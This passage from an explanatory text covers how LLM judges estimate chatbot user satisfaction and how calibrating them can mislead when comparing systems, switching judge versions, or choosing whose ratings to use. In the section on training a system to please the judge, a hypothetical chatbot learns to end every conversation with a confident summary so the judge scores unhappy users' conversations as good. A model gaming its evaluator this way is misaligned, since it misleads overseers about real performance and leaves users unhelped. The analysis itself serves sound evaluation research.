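Correcting a model's average score can still leave it disagreeing with human markers about individual essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score student essays, including 977 Brazilian essays marked from 0 to 1,000. For 56% of all the essays, one of the harshest models gave a failing score and the human marker gave a pass. Correcting the model's average harshness with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed with the model and failed with the human marker. The two therefore still disagreed about whether 26% of the essays should pass. Some of these disagreements may be due to errors in the human scores.

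### Comparing two systems

A company may calibrate a judge on one chatbot and use the same error rates for another. Suppose that 70% of users are satisfied with each of two chatbots, A and B. For A, the model scores 80% of satisfied and 30% of dissatisfied users' conversations as good. It is more lenient towards B, for which the rates are 85% and 40%. The shares of "good" scores are 65% for A and 71.5% for B. Applying A's error rates to B gives

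θ = (0.715 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.83

B appears to be 13 points better than A, although users like them equally. The correction has doubled the false 6.5-point difference in the raw scores, because it divides any mismatch by J. If only 65% of users were satisfied with B, the same calculation would give 78.5%, so B would appear clearly better than A despite being worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

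| Method | Estimated lead (truth: +4.8 points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inversion, one shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inversion, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Separate calibrations removed the confident wrong answer but didn't produce a good one. Inversion became almost useless because Gemma's J was so low, and the tuned method got the direction right but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and checking whether the two values differ. That check would have caught the problem in biology. In mathematics, the values of J weren't clearly different, yet the shared calibration put Gemma behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, when the true difference was only 0.3 points.

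One reason for unequal leniency is that a judge can make the same mistakes as the system it marks. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, marking other models' answers against its own. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. A judge of customer conversations could similarly approve a wrong answer from a chatbot built on the same underlying model.

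A company with volunteered ratings can calibrate the judge separately for each chatbot version by including the version in X and inverting within each one. Exclusion then has to hold only within each version, but each version needs enough ratings to estimate the judge's error pattern.

Using several judges can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on sets of 100 response pairs, which gave 1,000 votes per set. In one subject area, they found a significant difference in 79% of the sets when they treated the votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

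### When the judge changes

The arithmetic for chatbots A and B also applies to comparing one chatbot in March and April if the company replaces its judge in between. A more lenient new judge makes satisfaction appear to rise even if users feel the same.

Sunkavalli measured such changes in an audit whose hypotheses and main analyses were fixed before data collection. The 12 models differed in average harshness by up to 219 points on the 1,000-point Brazilian scale, although their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. All five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a shift. In the largest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite, so newer models weren't consistently harsher or more lenient.

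These were changes between named releases, and the audit found no model whose scores changed while its name stayed the same. It checked for this by having every model rescore the same 12 essays at intervals, because on a hosted service the same name can later refer to a different version. The repeated scoring revealed that the provider had withdrawn access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. Sunkavalli had also wrongly predicted that harshness could change without affecting agreement with human scores. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons.

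Scoring a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. For customer conversations, this check can show that the scores have changed, but human ratings are needed to tell whether the new judge is more generous to satisfied users, dissatisfied users or both. A company that keeps its transcripts can more simply rescore all of them with the new version, including those with human ratings, and repeat the whole analysis.

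Using the new version of the judge only for new conversations is riskier. If most human ratings come from older conversations, the judge's version is related to whether a conversation has a human rating, so the company's choice itself violates exclusion. Including the version in X solves this only if each version has enough human ratings.

### Training a system to please the judge

Developers also use judges' decisions to train chatbots. Hossain and colleagues note that a judge may pick the better of two responses, and the developer then trains the chatbot to prefer responses like that one. This training can change the error pattern that earlier corrections relied on.

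Training a chatbot on the judge's scores rewards it for satisfying more users, but also for producing conversations that the judge scores as good even when the user is dissatisfied. Suppose the chatbot in the running example learns to end every conversation with a confident summary of how it solved the problem. The satisfied share stays at 70%, but the judge now scores 85% of satisfied users' conversations as good instead of 80%, and 45% of dissatisfied users' conversations instead of 30%. The share of "good" scores rises from 65% to 73%. Inversion with the old error rates now puts satisfaction at 86%, although it is still 70%.

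Exclusion may still hold after training, because the judge can be misled equally often by respondents' and non-respondents' conversations. New ratings would then reveal the new error pattern, and inversion would give the right answer again:

θ = (0.73 − 0.45) / (0.85 − 0.45) = 0.70

However, J has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, so the estimate is less precise and more sensitive to violations of its assumptions. If training continued until every conversation got a "good" score, J would be zero.

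Choosing among many versions has a similar effect without any training. If a company tries 50 prompts for its chatbot and keeps the one with the highest judge score, it will tend to select a prompt that the judge overrates. Checking the winner with a different judge helps only to the extent that the two judges make different errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between leading models from different companies, so some of the error is likely to survive. Ratings from users of the chosen version are a better check, but if users volunteer them, the analyst still has to account for who chose to respond.

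### Whose judgement the estimate recovers

So far, Y has been the rating that the user gave or would have given. It is easy to confuse Y with what a typical user would say, what a trained annotator would say, or whether the conversation was good for the user. The same transcripts and model scores can lead to different answers depending on which human judgements the analyst combines them with.

Suppose annotators in the running example would call 80% of conversations good, because they check whether the chatbot answered the question and don't know how long the user had already been waiting. Compared with the annotators' verdicts, the model scores 75% of good conversations and 25% of bad ones as good. Inversion gives

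θ = (0.65 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.80

With users' own ratings, inversion gives 70%. Both estimates are correct, but they measure different things. The equations contain only the ratings that respondents supplied, so they estimate the average of that kind of rating. Combining a few hundred annotator labels with the model's scores therefore doesn't estimate customers' satisfaction, however carefully the annotators work. In the JD.com data, too, annotators supplied the ratings.

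A typical user's opinion can also differ from the average of users' own ratings. Suppose that six in ten users would be satisfied with any given conversation. The average of their own ratings is 60%, but most users would be satisfied with each conversation, so the share of conversations that would satisfy most users is 100%. A prompt that asks a model to judge as a typical customer may seem to measure the second figure, but after inversion with users' own ratings, the result estimates the 60%.

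None of these ratings necessarily measures the user's interest. A customer may give a thumbs up to a clear, friendly, but wrong answer about a tax deadline. That rating correctly records the customer's satisfaction, and inversion will count the answer as good. Finding out whether the chatbot helped requires a different outcome, such as whether the answer was correct or the refund arrived. The same method could estimate that outcome if it were missing for some users, but exclusion would need a new justification. Ratings also depend on how the request is worded and when it is made. A rating given a week later may reflect what happened after the conversation, so a late follow-up survey doesn't necessarily recover the rating users would have given when they closed the window.

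### Conversations with no single right rating

Some users could reasonably give either rating, for example when a chatbot solves half of a problem or gives a correct answer in an irritating way. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish asking people to choose one option from asking them to mark every option they consider reasonable. They prove that, even if nobody makes a mistake, one generally can't infer from single choices what people would have marked, unless the available options cover every case.

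For example, 70% of users might consider their conversation clearly good and 30% clearly bad. Or 50% might consider it clearly good, 20% clearly bad and 30% somewhere in between, with two thirds of them choosing "good" when they have to pick. Both populations would produce 70% good ratings, so even with no ratings missing, the data would not show which population produced them.

The ambiguity can also affect which model looks like the best judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five models on comments that people had rated for toxicity. One answer option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the data didn't show how many of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If 30% of them would have, the model with the highest ordinary agreement matched the human raters' decisions about which comments to remove in 55% of cases, about 34% less often than the best model, which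 matched them in 84%. If 20% or fewer would have, the model with the highest ordinary agreement was the best one. The ratings can't test which assumption is right.

Adding an option such as "partly helpful" would let users report a mixed opinion directly. Guerdan and colleagues also find that collecting three ratings per item instead of one makes it easier to choose a good judge. Several outsiders can rate the same comment or transcript, but only the user can say how satisfied they were.
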